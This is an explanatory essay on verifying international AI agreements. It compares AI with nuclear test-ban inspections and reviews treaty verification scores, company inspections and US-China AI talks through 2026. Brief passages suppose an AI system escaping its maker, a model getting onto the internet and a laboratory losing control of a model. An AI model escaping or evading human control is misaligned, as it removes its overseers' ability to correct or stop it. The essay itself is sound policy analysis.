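In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to check might also spy. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a scientific calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

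Daley expects the same dispute over AI, but worse. Monitors who inspect a data center could learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. Someone might work out a laboratory's schedule even from a series of simple compliance reports, by combining them with satellite images and hiring records. Future AI could extract still more from the same stored data.

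A government that fears spying will offer inspectors less access. Its rival will then be less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country will use that doubt to demand tougher inspections, which will increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes cryptographic techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. A laboratory might use them to prove that a training run stayed below the threshold without disclosing anything else about it. If such proofs were inexpensive and reliable, laboratories would no longer have to reveal more information to provide more assurance.

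Daley takes this possibility seriously but notes that recent work has reduced leaks only in six limited tasks, not across a whole treaty that a hostile state is trying to exploit. Even better cryptography would not reveal undeclared chips, because the proofs cover only declared ones. Finding the rest would still take satellites, supply records, informants or inspections. Daley therefore aims only to "make consequential cheating detectable early enough to answer". He wants the two sides to test the methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

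Other researchers have reached cautious conclusions about verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, treats the conflict between transparency and security as a central challenge but concludes that verification "may be workable". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues described approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary, and added that they vary in maturity and need more testing.

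### How good do the checks have to be?

Nuclear treaties never had perfect checks, and nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements operate without any oversight, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center at Uppsala University. The center regards this lack of oversight as a political choice.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, uses some of the center's data to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification was. The score covers six features, including whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access carry the most weight.

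| Agreement | Parties | Verification score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty (INF) | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | Iran and six powers | 48.82 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many countries | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many countries | 17.35 |
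| Seabed Treaty | Many countries | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but danger only partly explains the scores. Biological weapons can be terrible, yet the convention that bans them has very weak verification. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar power to insist on them. For AI, they think reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events are more feasible than deep access to systems and training data.

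The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. The team produced them during a two-day research event in April 2026 and chose the weights itself. The scores also rate a treaty's provisions, which may differ from what happens in practice. New START came second, though its inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Still, the pattern gives some reason to think that two roughly equal AI powers could accept stricter checks than a worldwide treaty would contain.

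Cheating can also be discovered without formal inspections. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program and that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found violations in Iran. An AI agreement might likewise depend on employees reporting secret projects, so protecting them could matter as much as better sensors.

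### Inspectors inside private companies

Governments negotiated nuclear limits on weapons they owned, but most of the evidence needed to verify an AI agreement would come from companies with trade secrets to protect. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules for them. On 28 July 2026, leading figures at all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools that would help pace automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. This weakens the argument that the industry would reject any monitoring, though requesting support for tools is much easier than opening a data center to a rival's inspectors.

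In late 2026, some AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. This weakens the claim that AI companies could never admit inspectors without losing their secrets, but it falls well short of treaty verification, because the companies chose to let the evaluators in and China has no particular reason to believe what they report. Under New START, by contrast, Russian inspectors came to American bases and did their own counts of the weapons.

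The evaluators fit better with the recommendation in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks. A government that can't find out what its own companies are training could not make a credible declaration to anyone else. Domestic inspection would also show which records are useful and how much they reveal, and negotiators would need to know both before offering a rival the same access.

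## Whether the United States and China could agree on AI risks

Any international inspection of AI would have to include China, the other leading AI power. After its February 2025 workshop, Wolfsthal's program at the Federation of American Scientists proposed the more modest step of creating dedicated channels for nuclear powers to discuss AI in nuclear command, control, and communications. They would begin with confidence-building measures and shared terminology, and leave more ambitious agreements for later.

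Starting with terminology addresses the risk that two governments will understand the same promise differently. Suppose both promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. One may mean that an officer has to turn the key, and the other that people must also check the warning that prompted the order. Each could keep the promise as it understands it and still accuse the other of breaking it.

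Wolfsthal's own paper for the workshop supports part of this approach. Several nuclear powers already say that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he took this as evidence that "areas of agreement and even consensus are possible". But he also warned that a step that looks sensible to the country taking it can alarm its rival. China, for instance, might combine large numbers of underwater drones with AI models of the ocean to find American missile submarines, and better definitions would not make that less threatening to the United States.

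### What the program heard about China

Two academic specialists informed the workshop's discussion of China. The Federation of American Scientists reported that each country assumes the other is combining AI with its nuclear forces, possibly to its own detriment. Participants feared that a government might even believe its rival had connected its warning system directly to its launchers. That belief would be dangerous even if false, because a government that expects an automatic launch has more reason to strike first.

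Some of the experts suggested that China is enlarging its arsenal because it doubts that its forces would survive an attack. AI that searches images and sensor data could help the United States find China's mobile missiles. Chinese submarines are a poor alternative because their loud engines make them easier to detect. But AI might also help China work out where American sensors are looking and hide its launchers from them.

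This explanation of the buildup is only a hypothesis, and the participants had little public information about Chinese thinking. But if it is right, a promise about who decides to launch would do little to reassure China, which would want limits on American tracking. Wolfsthal doubted any president would order those limits.

Participants thought President Xi might be warier of AI than his military is. He might also see AI as something China could discuss with other countries without limiting its nuclear buildup. That would give Beijing a reason to talk, but Washington could end up with talks on AI instead of the nuclear negotiations it wants.

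In September 2025 the program held a forum on AGI in the US Capitol for about 80 people. Participants cautioned against treating US-Chinese competition as a simple or symmetric race, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). American companies often emphasize breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through existing industries and reach 90 percent adoption by 2030. Several participants also thought competition between companies was driving the race more than governments were.

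New START set equal ceilings for the United States and Russia, which wanted similar nuclear forces. But if the United States cares most about having the best model and China about using adequate ones widely, the United States would give up more under an equal cap on large training runs. China's priorities may change, though, and participants saw signs that its leaders were paying more attention to advanced AI.

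The forum distinguished two ways AI could lead to a confrontation. Governments might escalate *over* AI, by taking drastic steps to gain a lead or hold a rival back. They might also escalate *through* AI, if systems used in cyber operations or military decisions caused a miscalculation. A communication channel would help more with the second danger, where a government could explain that an incident was an accident, than with the first, where its actions would be deliberate.

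Wolfsthal led the project, but Stephenson wrote all three papers that participants read before the forum. In his paper on China, Stephenson calls the analogy with nuclear arms control imperfect but a useful reminder that rivals must manage competition and reduce risk at the same time. He mentions proposals for sharing information about AI incidents. After the forum, the only international measure among the Federation of American Scientists' policy options was closer coordination with allies, and the options did not include a channel to Beijing.

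### The Biden–Xi understanding of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, and the White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

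The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had already been running a track 2 dialogue (talks between unofficial experts of rival countries) on the subject since 2019. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits these talks with laying the groundwork for the understanding, though Brookings is judging its own work. Participants at Wolfsthal's workshop also recommended track 2 talks, and this history gives their advice some support.

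Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy describes the understanding as "a clear red line". The understanding clearly covers a machine that launches weapons on its own, but little else. Its wording doesn't define "control" or specify when a decision begins.

John Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI center, welcomes the understanding but calls it nonbinding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) worries more about AI that shapes what leaders believe before they decide. For example, an AI system might misread a satellite image, and an analyst might use the result in a report without mentioning where it came from. The president would still make the decision, but would base it on the system's error.

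The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, which committed them to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden–Xi sentence has no equivalent of "informing", which would cover warning and intelligence. The 2022 paper does not mention AI, however, and Shanahan notes that the State Department dropped similar language from its declaration on military AI before publishing the final version.

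Biden and Xi could reach their understanding without verification because it required little of either country. The United States had already addressed the subject in a national security memo a month earlier, and neither country had to give up a capability it was known to want. A government that secretly broke the promise would also endanger itself, since its own machine might start a war by mistake. Verification would have been nearly impossible anyway, because inspectors would have had to examine software in a rival's most secret systems, and the rival could have changed the software after they left.

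This reasoning is weaker for a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. Such a country might think automatic retaliation is worth the risk, as Lowther and McGiffin did in the United States. If China does doubt that its forces would survive, it may be tempted too.

### Would China sign and cheat?

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, reject AI arms control entirely. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China wants an agreement because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else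 slowed down.

They add that inspectors would have nothing useful to count. A lawyer, a hacker and a biologist could all use the same model on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in its owner's equipment. (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. This has no bearing on whether the argument is right.)

Their evidence about China's intentions is thin: trade disputes with China, German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. These cases show that governments have cheated on agreements, but not what Beijing plans to do about AI. Still, the argument doesn't really depend on China's intentions, because an American president would have reason to refuse a limit if China could gain a large advantage by breaking it and the United States couldn't find out in time.

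Versailles also shows that better monitoring isn't enough, because other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty and lacked the will to stop it. Daley wants to detect cheating on an AI agreement early enough for the other side to respond, but detection achieves little if nobody is prepared to act.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise. This policy is also hard to monitor. They cite an alleged scheme to misstate the destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Denial is still easier to enforce than a treaty in one respect, because American officials can act when a company sells a chip, but to enforce a treaty they would need to know what is already running in China. Even a perfectly enforced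 export ban, however, would not give Washington a way to learn that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model.

### Measures that survive cheating

One way to judge a proposal is by what a country would lose if its rival ignored it. With a hotline, the country would lose almost nothing. It would also lose little by keeping AI out of its own launch orders, which protects it from its own mistakes whatever the other side does. Dodge and Hochberg's warning applies much less to such measures, because neither side gives up a useful capability in return for a promise.

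MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a proposal along these lines in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the two governments to exchange technical practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, without negotiating an arms control agreement. The talks would not cover export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, a lesson they draw from the stalled Geneva talks. CNAS (2026) similarly argues for moving talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with the details.

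Even modest exchanges carry some risk. A laboratory's methods for testing whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal which skills matter most for building one. A rival alerted to an accident learns that something has gone wrong and perhaps what the system could do, so governments will be tempted to send such alerts late or leave out the important parts. A hotline also fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

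The argument for narrow measures fails when a country has to give up something valuable. If the United States stopped training its most powerful models while China secretly continued, it would give up the benefits of those models and might also lose its lead. It would therefore want proof that China had stopped too, and the two countries would again face all the difficulties of verification.

The prohibition on superintelligence that Wolfsthal signed belongs in this group, although if any superintelligent system would escape its maker, neither country would gain by building one first, and each has its own reason to hold back. But holding back alone wouldn't protect a country from a system that escaped in the other. And if either government believes it could keep control, it will see an advantage in building one, even if the other expects a disaster. Talks about test results might narrow that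 disagreement, which is probably the best reason to think modest exchanges could eventually lead to a larger agreement.

### The talks of 2026

China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS found in early May 2026 that no further discussions had taken place. Later that month, the two leaders met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree* (2026).

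The two governments used different names for the dialogue. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American title does not mean that the talks are about the kind of system Wolfsthal wants to prohibit. Officials can easily translate between the names, but the mismatch suggests why Wolfsthal's program wanted to begin with shared terms.

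The lack of an agreed definition of "incident" is a more serious gap. New START specified which missile movements Russia had to report and how far in advance. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, one government might report a model that briefly got onto the internet while the other waited until somebody was hurt.

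Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. MacCarthy and Schonander recommended something similar. Such an exchange would not limit what either country builds, and Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

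Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in several ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the last would let a commander start an operation and leave every later choice to machines.

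Bessent's account goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But human "involvement" is a weaker requirement than human "control", since a person can be involved by approving a machine's recommendation without checking it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

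In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said rivalry over AI would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, since that promise requires little of either side, but an agreement to limit training would be harder to separate from a dispute over chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

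Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies endorsed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China had already agreed to exchange alerts with each other, so that promise is unlikely to be why they didn't sign. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

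Perry World House, a global policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, started a project in November that it hopes will use the interest in AI risks to revive cooperation on nuclear ones. It plans to look for measures that Beijing might accept. The project's founding paper acknowledges that rapid technological change could make agreements short-lived, but argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. It adds that commercial testing standards are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programs. The point about slow adoption is more convincing for NC3, where old hardware slows the adoption of AI, than for the companies' own models, which can change a great deal during negotiations.
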